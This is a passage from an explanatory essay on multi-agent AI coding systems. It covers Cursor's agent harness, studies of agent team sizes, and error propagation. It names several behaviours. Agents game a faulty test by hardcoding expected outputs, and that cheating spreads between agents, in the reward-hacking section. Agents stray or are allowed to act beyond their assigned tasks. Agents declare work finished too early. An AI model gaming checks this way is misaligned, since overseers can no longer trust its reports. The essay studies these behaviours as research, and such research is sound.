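The last of these problems was excessive caution. Models have learned from working in existing codebases, with people watching, to leave the core code alone, and Cursor's agents did so even when the core needed to change. This habit is usually good, but in a project with no human maintainers, early mistakes in the core remain while agents build around them.

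Cursor's remedy is to let agents break code deliberately. An agent that thinks a core change is worthwhile can make it, even outside its own task, and leave a comment explaining why. Everything that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that runs into one of these errors finds the comment and updates its own part. During the browser project, workers had caused problems by straying outside their tasks to fix errors, so the comment is important because it lets other agents follow the change.

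### Notes for the next agent

The comments in the code are an example of stigmergy, the biologists' term for coordinating by altering the surroundings instead of communicating directly, as ants and termites do. Cursor has extended the idea with a folder called the Field Guide. The agents write and edit everything in it, and the harness puts its index page into the context window of every new agent. Cursor's only rule is a limit on the number of lines.

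Agents need such notes because their weights do not change while they work, so a new instance remembers nothing of the last one's work. Lin thinks surprises are the most useful thing to record, since the model already knows what is unsurprising. The line limit means agents must remove old notes to make room for better ones. Lin calls the early results promising but gives no separate figures for the guide. The guide also shares the main danger of a message board, which is that one false note could mislead every later agent.

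The redesigned system uses several kinds of reviewer to catch mistakes. One might see everything the worker did, another only the finished code, and another only the whole codebase. Cursor also tried reviewers that ran on different models. The reviewers tended to miss different mistakes, so a combination caught more than any one of them. Review costs much less than the work it checks, and Lin suspects it did a lot to keep quality up.

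### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

To test the redesign, Cursor had its old and new harnesses each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual but no source code, copy of the program, tests or internet access. Cursor graded the results with a test suite from the SQLite project of millions of database queries with known answers. The agents did not know the suite existed, so they could not write code just to pass it. Cursor's staff also checked the finished code for cheating and shortcuts.

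Cursor tried four setups. In two, a single model, either GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5, did both the planning and the work. In the other two, either Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 planned, and the cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work. In each setup, the old and new harnesses had the same models and the same amount of time.

After four hours, the runs with the new harness had passed 73% to 85% of the tests, and those with the old one had passed 11% to 77%. With the new harness, all four mixes eventually passed every test. The agents' behaviour differed more than their scores did.

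| Measure | Models | Old harness | New harness |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Merge conflicts | Grok 4.5 | More than 70,000 in about two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages (major components) | Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code | Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of engine code | Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | 19,013 | 4,645 |

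Under the old harness, the Grok agents made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the pace of the new run. Most of this effort was wasted. The most contested file had 1,173 agents working on it, and the 54 packages included three separate ones for SQL, the database query language. Conflicts were still accelerating when Cursor paused the run.

Most of the fall in conflicts came from making far fewer commits, and better division of the work seems to have mattered more than faster tools. The old run had about one conflict per commit. At a seventieth of the old pace, the new run would have made some 2,000 commits in four hours, and there could have been as many as one conflict for every two commits. That pace is only about eight commits a minute, so the new run hardly needed software that can handle 1,000 a second.

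In the Fable mix, both harnesses passed the full suite, but the old one needed six and a half times as much code. A customer who looked only at the final score would think the two equally good, but the larger codebase would be harder to change. The old Opus run needed four times as much code as the new one and still reached only 97%.

The weights were identical within each comparison, so the models alone cannot explain the difference. Grok 4.5 produced a mass of conflicts under one set of rules and an orderly program under another. Someone who saw only the old run might have concluded that the model could not work in large groups. The conduct observed in a population of agents, good or bad, always depends partly on how the population is organised.

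The experiment doesn't show which change helped most, because Cursor changed the prompts, version control, conflict handling and reviews all at once. Cursor reports only one pair of runs for each mix and no properly graded run by a lone agent. The tests check whether a database gives the right answers, but not how fast it is or whether it survives a power cut. Cursor also has an interest in Grok 4.5, not just the harness. Lin calls it "our" model, and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that SpaceX recently bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion.

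A good organisation does not suit every model. Cursor had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model took emphatic wording in the prompts more literally than the others and went into runaway spirals that Cursor had not seen before. Cursor had no time to adjust the prompts, so it used GPT-5.5 instead. Groth had the opposite experience, as his output rose steeply when he changed the model and kept the same setup. Cursor and Groth can both be right, because an organisation works only if its agents respond to its rules as the designers expect.

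### From experiment to everyday use

Other developers have run into the same collisions. In October 2026, Senko Rašić set Claude to build a browser from scratch, with no technical guidance, using the leftover weekly allowance of a $100-a-month subscription. Claude at first ran many subagents in parallel on different features, but they edited the same files. It then spent so much time and so many tokens on the conflicts that the project seemed about to collapse (Rašić, 2026, *AI is building me a web browser*).

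Rašić solved this by allowing only one agent to work at a time. Each feature now goes through writing, review and testing before the next one starts. Claude still uses subagents, but to keep its context window clear rather than to save time. After seven weeks, the browser had about 400,000 lines of code, not counting tests, and Rašić was using it to read websites, although it still had trouble with complex JavaScript applications. It was built with a newer model, Opus 5.5, and over a much longer time than Cursor's browser, so the comparison is loose. But for someone in no hurry, working in sequence was a simpler way to avoid conflicts than building a new version control system.

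Cursor has turned its research into a product. Lindh's *Introducing Projects* describes a coordinator that writes no code and can direct thousands of subagents over months of work. The agents record what they learn in shared files, much like the Field Guide, so when one agent works out how to test a service, later agents can follow its instructions. Cursor says that new users get 30% more batches of changes merged, and that people who mainly use Projects merge six times as many. The second figure probably overstates the product's effect, since people with many routine changes to make have the most reason to use it.

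Since November 2026, several people have been able to share a Cursor project, each with their own coordinator. The coordinators exchange messages and look for overlaps. Khandelwal explains in *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer* that if one person's feature reads from a database that a colleague is restructuring, their agents agree in advance on who goes first. In Cursor's earlier experiments, all the agents worked towards one goal from one set of instructions, but these coordinators answer to different people, who may want different things. In all of Khandelwal's examples, both people gain from cooperating, and none shows what the coordinators do when a designer wants to remove a page that an engineer wants to keep.

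## When do more agents help, and when do they spread errors?

Cursor's SQLite test compared two ways of organising a group but did not include a lone agent. Researchers at Google and MIT included one in a smaller-scale study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which gave the same tasks to a single agent and to four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated as equals until they agreed. A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also let subagents message one another.

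The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total computation, so an agent working alone got more turns than any one member of a team.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

The table gives the average share of tasks that each arrangement solved.

| Kind of task | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Best team |
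| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

In relative terms, the largest gain was 80.8%, for orchestrated teams on financial analysis. The largest loss was 70%, for independent agents on planning, where they solved 17% of the tasks. Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was a loss of 0.3%.

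Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read news about regulation, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on its operations. A single agent read the sources one at a time and covered too few of them. In the Minecraft tasks, however, the steps depend on one another. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. In an orchestrated team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting.

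Needless subtasks are expensive when the budget is fixed. Each run had about 4,800 tokens for reasoning. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, which leaves about 670 tokens for each turn, while an orchestrated team took 27.7 turns and had about 170 tokens for each. From these averages, Kim and colleagues estimated the number of turns T that a team of n agents needs:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

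The exponent is above 1, so turns increase faster than the number of agents. The formula predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. Deployed agents can usually use far more than 4,800 tokens, so coordination should hurt them less than it did here.

The study's most reliable statistical finding is that extra agents help less on tasks that a single agent already does well. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding more agents tended to make no difference or make the results worse. This rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. The decentralised teams' small gain on office tasks is an exception. As models improve, single agents will pass 45% on more of today's tasks, and the case for using teams on them will weaken. But people will also give the models harder tasks, and some of those will be easy to divide among agents.

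Newer models show much the same pattern. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports that general-purpose team designs did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks and on writing a whole code repository from a description. Splitting the work was more useful for in-depth research and everyday tasks. The ranking stayed the same with GPT-5.6 Luna. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, advises developers to use a single agent until they can identify a phase of broad exploration where parallel work is clearly better.

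The best team size in these studies is small. With an older Gemini model, Kim and colleagues' teams did best with seven agents, and with a stronger one, orchestrated teams gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents, though total use kept rising as teams grew, and token counts don't measure quality. Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once, but they were building a web browser, which has hundreds of parts to work on, while a benchmark question rarely has more than a handful.

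### Do more agents make more mistakes?

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of the increase in wrong answers. The rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Overall, independent agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks, orchestrated teams on 46.3% and single agents on 46.6%.

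The orchestrator's checks caught some mistakes. Orchestrated teams failed to use something they had established earlier in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline runs. Independent agents did no better than the baseline on this measure because nobody compared their work. Hybrid teams, which had more communication channels, had coordination failures such as misread messages and clashing assignments in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for teams in which all messages went through the orchestrator.

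An orchestrator can also lose correct answers. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on graduate-level science questions. At least one agent in the group had the right answer 95.5% of the time, but the group's final answer was right only 87.4% of the time, so the group failed to use a correct answer that an agent had found on about one question in twelve.

### How much of the gain survives an equal budget?

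Claude Research's 90.2% gain over a single agent came partly from a larger token budget. Across several studies that gave a single agent the same budget as a team, the team's remaining advantage depended mainly on whether the agents had to find information.

Using more agents does not seem to help with questions that require linking several facts, such as finding the birthplace of a certain film's director. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team, including debates and teams with fixed roles, on such questions. The agents had no tools, and the single agent and each team had the same limit on reasoning tokens.

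With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% over four models and two sets of questions. A team that divided the question into steps averaged 37.9%, and a debating team 38.8%. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single agent and the debaters practically tied, at 42.6% and 42.0%. Teams did clearly better only at 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning. Agents did not have to use all the tokens they were allowed, and the single agents typically used fewer than the teams.

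Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team's members pass on. If the messages are produced from C alone, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. An ideal reader of the full text will therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the summary.

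Real models do not make perfect use of the text they are given, and Tran and Kiela tested the effect of this by damaging the text. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the team that worked in steps. At 70% the team was clearly better, perhaps because dividing the question helped it separate the useful text from the noise. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead, so a long context alone may not justify using one.

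The theorem also assumes that the team has no information the single agent lacks. Claude Research breaks this assumption, since its subagents can together read more web pages than fit in one context window. A team might therefore do better than a single agent even on an equal budget, and two studies of agents with tools suggest that it does.

*SwarmBench* (2026) let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent keep reasoning and revising until it had cost as much as a team led by the same model. The extra spending improved its results on most tasks, but the team still did better on three of four. This may be partly because the team's helpers seem to have included other models with different strengths.

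*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied agents that answer questions from data. Its harness rejected a GPT-5.5 agent's answer until the agent had made as many model calls as an orchestrated team. The extra calls recovered little of the team's advantage. The agent typically looked something up once and then repeated its answer until the harness accepted it. In 50% to 86% of runs, the repeated answer was the one it had given before looking anything up. On one set of research questions, these agents used the web in 5% of runs, compared with 98% of orchestrated runs.

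The team in that study may have done better because it was made to work through the question, which a single agent with a better prompt might also do. Its larger budget did not explain the gain. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that one agent, taking each role in turn within a single conversation, could match teams built from copies of the same model. It was also cheaper, because the model could reuse its processing of text it had already read. But the whole job must fit in one context window, and a single agent can't save time by working in parallel.

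Delegation can use more tokens and improve answers less. *Rethinking Scale* (Wang and Brorsson, 2026) tested 27 small open models on 20 sets of financial tasks. A single agent with tools improved answer quality by 4.85 on the paper's scale, using 8,040 tokens per question. A team of three specialists under a supervisor improved it by only 0.36 and used 14,618 tokens. The teams often failed because the supervisor could not complete a handoff or never delegated. The supervisor also sent each question to just one specialist, so the work was not divided, which may explain why the result differs from the 80.8% gain on financial analysis.

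### Does the orchestrator or the subagent need the better model?

A company that can afford only one strong model in a team has to decide whether to use it as the orchestrator or as a subagent. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the model in each role separately. Their orchestrators were Qwen3 models with 8 or 32 billion weights. The subagents, which searched the web, ran code or read files, had 1.7, 8 or 32 billion.

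On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that reasoned in writing before acting scored 23.0% with the smallest subagents, 23.0% with the middle size and 23.6% with the largest, which were nearly twenty times the size of the smallest. Without that reasoning, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%, so larger subagents only partly made up for its absence. Reasoning also cut the number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1 per question, because the orchestrator chose them more carefully.

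The small team matched a single 32-billion-parameter agent with the same tools on GAIA and beat it on competition mathematics, 55% to 45%. But a single 8-billion-parameter agent that reasoned and used the tools itself scored 21.8% on GAIA, only 1.2 points below the team. Most of the team's success on that benchmark therefore came from the reasoning rather than from having subagents. On mathematics, the team beat the single small agent by 15 points.

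Kim and colleagues found the opposite when they mixed strong and weak models on web research. In all three companies' model families, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents did better than a strong orchestrator with weak subagents. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents also beat a team of only strong models, scoring 42% against 32%.

The difference may lie in how much the subagents had to decide. The subagents in Żywot and colleagues' system usually carried out one search or one calculation, which even a small model can do. A subagent that researches a topic by itself has to choose its queries, judge its sources and decide when to stop, which is much of what an orchestrator does. If so, a company should spend most on the agents that make the hard decisions. Cursor's cheap workers could rebuild SQLite because the planners had already made the design decisions.

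### Cognition's objection

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued in June 2025 that developers should not build teams of agents. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a team asked to copy the game Flappy Bird. The subagent assigned the background misunderstands and builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros., while another makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine the two mismatched pieces.

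Sending both subagents the full request would prevent the misunderstanding, but they could still choose clashing visual styles, because instructions don't cover every such choice and neither subagent sees the other's. Yan concluded that agents should share the full record of their work, and that developers should remember that every action contains decisions that may conflict with another agent's. The simplest way to follow both principles is to use one agent, with a second model that condenses the history when a job grows too long.

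Sharing the full conversation with every agent in a team uses many tokens because, as *The Harness Effect* (2026) points out, each agent has to reread the conversation as it grows. If ten agents each read a shared record of 50,000 tokens, the team has processed half a million tokens before doing anything new.

Anthropic published its account of Claude Research the next day. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, writes that the two posts described similar problems and the same first workable use for teams, agents that only read, although the posts look opposed. Two subagents that misjudge a web page do not damage each other's work, and the orchestrator can compare their reports before anything depends on them. Kim and colleagues found losses on software tasks and gains on financial research, which is consistent with this.

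Cursor is a harder case for Cognition because hundreds of its agents write code at the same time. Its planners did make conflicting decisions, as Yan had predicted. By using shared design documents, Cursor in effect accepted Yan's diagnosis, but it kept its agents writing in parallel. Yan replies that projects such as Cursor's browser have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. The SQLite rebuild also has such a test. A test suite can detect that a database gives wrong answers, but not that half of a game is in the wrong style.

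Cognition itself now uses several agents together, but lets only one of them write. In one of its systems, a reviewer agent checks the code that Devin produces and finds an average of two bugs in each batch of changes, about 58% of them severe. Cognition sells both Devin and the reviewer, and gives no figure for how many bugs the reviewer misses or reports by mistake.

The reviewer works best when it has seen none of Devin's earlier work, which seems to conflict with the advice to share everything. Yan says this is because a reviewer with a short context reads more carefully and, without the user's instructions, may question something the user was wrong to ask for. Devin then decides which reported bugs to fix, since it has those instructions. Sharing context therefore seems to matter most for agents whose work has to fit together, while a reviewer can benefit from starting without it.

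Another experiment put a cheaper model, SWE-1.5, in charge and let it consult a stronger one when it was stuck. SWE-1.5 was poor at recognising when it needed help and what to ask, so its own ability limited the quality of the work. This agrees with Żywot and colleagues' emphasis on the agent in charge. The arrangement worked well when both models were strong.

Cognition also lets a managing Devin split large tasks among other Devins. At first, the managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they did not know well, and wrote them as if the subagents had the same context. The subagents did not pass on findings that other agents needed. Yan says each of these problems has required dedicated work, which is still going on. Yan also calls swarms of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction".

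### How a fault travels

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 kinds of failure in more than 1,600 records of runs and grouped them into three categories. Specification failures come from the instructions or system design, as when a vague brief sent two of Claude Research's subagents to the same semiconductor question. Failures of alignment between agents include Cursor's planners inventing rival designs. In verification failures, nobody checks the result properly, or an agent declares the job finished too early.

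To test which of these failures a team of agents will recover from, Chen and colleagues inserted five of them into a chain of calculations, in which each stage used the result of the one before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the calculations, with 30 runs for each failure. They then presented the same calculations as a loan application that passed through an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager. The table shows how often the final result was still correct.

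| Inserted fault | Plain arithmetic | Loan application |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains false information | 0% | 0% |
| Subagents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

A tool failure is easy to notice, and in the plain version the agent did the sum itself. An ambiguous instruction is harder, but the agent sometimes guessed what it meant, and the job titles in the loan version seemed to help. The other three faults gave the agent no sign that anything was wrong, so it carried on with a wrong number, and so did every later stage. Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 produced almost the same pattern, although Opus recovered from conflicting outputs in 10% of runs.

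Retrying did not help with these hidden faults. The false information was still in the context, so the agent made the same mistake and took longer. Chen and colleagues also tested a repair that restored the chain to a correct earlier state. It appeared to work, but mostly because the researchers had specified which state was correct, which a deployed system would have to identify without help.

A hidden fault at the first stage did more damage in longer chains, spoiling an average of 0.9 later stages in a chain of three and 4.7 in a chain of seven. Arithmetic tasks exaggerate this effect, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. If the first stage passes on 14 instead of 12, every later sum is wrong even if each agent does its own part perfectly. By contrast, a wrong date in one of three research reports may spoil only a single sentence.

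Deep hierarchies and long pipelines can both spread errors because each agent relies only on the previous agent's account. An independent check partway through would limit the spread. In Cursor's system, the compiler catches some mistakes, but it can't detect a false statement in a design document.

### How cheating spreads

The agents in those chains passed on mistakes they hadn't detected. Cheating is different, because an agent that sees a teammate cheat can still work honestly. Vaid (2026) tested what agents do in that position in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and were preregistered, meaning Vaid fixed the designs, predictions and analyses before running them.

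Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so a correct program could not pass. Suppose the program has to add two numbers and the test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent would submit a correct program that fails the test, or stop and report the fault. An agent could cheat by adding a line that returns 5 when both numbers are 2. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

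When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it failed. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated.

Working with other agents did not cause the cheating. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid showed this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of a team with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated.

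Seeing another agent cheat had a much larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. A single example was usually enough to lead an agent to cheat. In a later experiment, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Agents may copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance suggests that the system tolerates cheating, whatever the rules say. They may also copy it because it shows them how to pass a test they could not otherwise pass. The experiments support both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. The cheat itself had not changed, so apparent permission clearly matters. But most agents still copied it, and most also copied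 a cheat labelled as rejected from the start, which suggests that learning the method matters too.

This makes rejection a weak defence. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always with a rejection beside it, cheated themselves. Rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could see how to cheat. Removing it might solve this, though Vaid has not tested that.

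Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. A second warning also helped. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note in the record beside an honest agent's code, rather than in the chat, made almost no difference.

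Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours but no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents kept silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

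Some agents cheated without an example to copy. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when the record was empty. An agent may conclude from repeated failures that honest work has no chance of passing.

The habit of cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation but faded when a new agent took over. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the normal level. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Since the weights did not change, a cheat could influence later work only through an agent's context window.

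The model also makes a great difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for Anthropic's models in general. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. About 80% of the agents in Vaid's experiments were GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model that developers are quite likely to use for subagents because OpenAI recommends it for routine subtasks.

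### Would cheating spread through a hierarchy?

These experiments show what happens when agents can see one another's graded work, but none had an orchestrator that split a task and delegated the parts. Deployed systems differ greatly in how far they allow such sharing. Subagents in Claude Research cannot see one another's work, so a cheat could reach a second subagent only through the lead agent's instructions. Cursor's workers do not exchange messages, but they read the same code and Field Guide. The message board in Google's Swarm is the closest of the three to Vaid's shared record.

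An orchestrator could stop a subagent's cheating or make it spread faster. It might notice that a subagent had written code just to pass one particular test, discard the work and tell no one. Or it might see only that the test had passed and recommend the method in its next twenty instructions. An instruction from an orchestrator would probably carry at least as much weight as a label in a file, but that is a guess. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says it is still very uncertain how agents will interact at scale.

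The 94% figure is also not a forecast for ordinary work, because every problem in the main experiments was impossible to pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Most real tests are correct, so an honest agent can usually succeed. It is not yet known how often a first cheat appears in a deployed group, or whether the effect extends beyond programming.

Vaid advises labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, like those Cursor used for the SQLite rebuild. Warnings should also reach the team before the system accepts any work, and honest agents may need a way to have an acceptance reversed. In a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), which Vaid cites, agents reported a cheat to their group but lacked the tools to stop it from spreading. A hierarchy has an advantage here if the orchestrator reads the report and has the authority to withdraw the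 work.

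## Does the workforce model fit?

People who build groups of agents often describe them as staff, with managers, workers and interns. The comparison is useful only if the groups resemble a firm in how they divide work, what the members cost and how well managers control them.

### Roles, budgets and retirement

In Claude Research and in Cursor's projects, a subagent does nothing until a superior gives it a task. The lead agent has rules about how much effort to put into each kind of question, which amount to a budget, and other agents review finished work. The user can stop any agent.

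Some developers take the comparison further. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, reports a talk by Clement Pang, who spent six months building Intent, an open-source system for directing agents. Pang advises organising agents like a company, with specialists that each have their own standing instructions. For example, one product-manager agent questions the user and writes a specification, while a second only criticises it. A fresh agent can also replace a long-running one before its context window fills up. The two exchange information, and then the old agent signs off, sometimes by writing "nice working with you".

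At the same event David Cramer, co-founder of the software company Sentry, advised developers not to have agents play roles. His agent, Junior, does nearly every job at Sentry with one set of instructions. Yet Junior has a company email address and submits code under its own name, and Cramer recommends treating it like an intern who takes the work away and comes back when finished or stuck. Pang has since made specialists optional in Intent. Both designs still involve assigning and supervising work, so job titles may be the least important part of the workforce comparison.

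Dismissal works differently for agents than for a firm's employees. An agent is replaced because its context window is filling up, and its replacement usually has the same weights. Firing an instance for bad work therefore helps only if something in its context caused the problem. Otherwise, the employer has to change the model.

### Does coordination cost set the size of the group?

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work so well. The business school IMD explains the answer with the example of yarn. Anyone who buys it on the market has to find a spinner, negotiate a price and write a contract. Inside a firm, a manager simply tells an employee what to do. But directing people is costly too, so a firm stops growing when

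marginal cost of organising inside the firm = marginal cost of using the market.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies the same rule to competing modules inside an AI system. The system needs enough modules to benefit from competition, but not so many that the overhead of running the competition outweighs the benefits.

Lin cites Coase to explain why Cursor's agents form a tree of planners and workers. In Lin's summary, coordination costs grow faster than the work, so organisations settle into tiers of limited units. This is a loose reading of Coase, who asked whether a firm should do a job itself or buy it from outside. Cursor's planners have no market to buy from. The closest choice they face is whether to do a task in one context window or hand it to another agent.

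*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) calls the cost of such a transfer "contextual transaction cost", and writes it as a weighted sum:

CTC = w₁τ + w₂H + w₃C + w₄D + w₅V + w₆G.

Here τ is the burden of tokens and delay, H the handoff, C the information lost in compression, D drift in meaning, V the work of checking and G the burden of governance. These burdens come mostly from making one agent's knowledge usable by another, whereas Coase's transaction costs came mostly from finding people and holding them to an agreement.

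In small teams on a fixed budget, this overhead limits size much as Coase would expect. By Kim and colleagues' formula, each new agent adds more turns than the last, with the fifth adding about 15 and the tenth about 25. Their teams did best with five to seven agents.

In larger projects, the limit on the number of agents depends heavily on the rules they work under. For example, Cursor's redesign removed most merge conflicts without changing the model. Often a person sets the limit, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's default of 20 subagents.

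*AOS-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents could find a better number of tasks to run at once. It gave five combinations of model and harness a stream or a burst of tasks on one small shared computer. Running several tasks at once captured most of the possible gain, and letting the agents adjust the number gave no measurable advantage over keeping it fixed. Coase's balance therefore describes the limit on some agent groups, but looking for it did not measurably help the agents in this test. Agents also have less reason to look for it than a firm does. A firm that hires too many people pays their wages for months, whereas a surplus subagent costs only the tokens it uses before it stops.

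### What planners and workers cost

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every one of Cursor's SQLite runs and more than 90% in most. Lin gives the total cost and the workers' cost for two of the runs, and the difference is the planners' cost, or the cost of management.

| Planner and worker models | Planners | Workers | Total | Planners' share |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.5 for both | $1,192 | $9,373 | $10,565 | 11% |
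| Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | $928 | $411 | $1,339 | 69% |

Planning cost roughly the same in both runs, and 97% of the difference came from the workers. If Opus used a tenth of the tokens in the second run, each of its tokens cost about twenty times as much as one of Composer's. Lin argues that a large task needs a frontier model at only a few points, such as the first division of the work and the main design decisions.

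Few human firms divide pay like this. A manager with eight staff would have to earn 16 times as much as each of them to take two thirds of the payroll. The GPT-5.5 run looks more like an ordinary company, because its workers together cost much more than its planners.

Wages also depend on what employees could earn elsewhere. Payment for tokens goes to whoever supplies the model, and the agent can't ask for more or leave for a competitor. A planner's large share of the bill therefore doesn't indicate status or bargaining power, and the customer can change that share by choosing another model.

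Spending less on management can raise the total cost, though. When Fable 5 did the planning, it cost about twice as much per token as Opus but used so few tokens that the planning cost slightly less. Its Composer workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's had, and the whole run cost substantially more. This could be because Fable 5's plans were less detailed and left more for the workers to figure out, but Cursor reports only one such run.

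### A firm made of copies

In the 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which AI does every job. The essay is about future AI that can do basically anything a person can, and Patel gives the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right. His main example is a Google in which copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, replace 30,000 middle managers. The copies review every code change and handle every negotiation according to one vision.

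Copying is the part of the workforce model that already exists. A harness can start hundreds of instances of a good AI model, and a company can copy the organisation too, because it is also software. Cursor has used its planners and workers on the browser, the kernels, mathematics problems and security flaws. Patel expects successful AI firms to reproduce in this way and evolve, though so far engineers choose which versions to keep.

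Today's agent products mostly lack the merging described in the essay, in which a central "mega-Sundar" uses summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations or changes to the weights to absorb whatever its copies learn. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". In today's products, the weights stay fixed during a job and agents exchange text. Cursor's Field Guide and Junior's shared memory are notes that later agents read. Although the Grok 4.5 agents in Cursor's old harness were copies of one model, they built three separate SQL packages.

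Patel also expects spending to concentrate at the top, and suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computation for its AI chief executive. The planner's share of spending was high in the Opus run, but this was because the workers were cheap, not because Cursor bought more planning. Patel predicts that firms will also distil their best models into specialised copies for particular jobs, whereas Pang's specialists differ only in their instructions.

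Patel uses Coase to argue that firms will grow, because copies can communicate easily. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) adds that a firm can duplicate an improvement across all its agents, which gives large firms a further advantage. Patel doubts that one firm would take over the economy, since a company that grows too large risks losing the market feedback on whether its plans work. These claims can't be tested on groups of agents that exist for only a few hours or weeks.

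The essay's most important claim for the workforce model is that everyone inside such a firm would pursue only the firm's interest. Patel expects conflict to arise instead between AI executives, who know everything about the company, and shareholders, who know almost nothing. Groth can hardly have read all the code the agents produced, and so was already in something like the shareholders' position.

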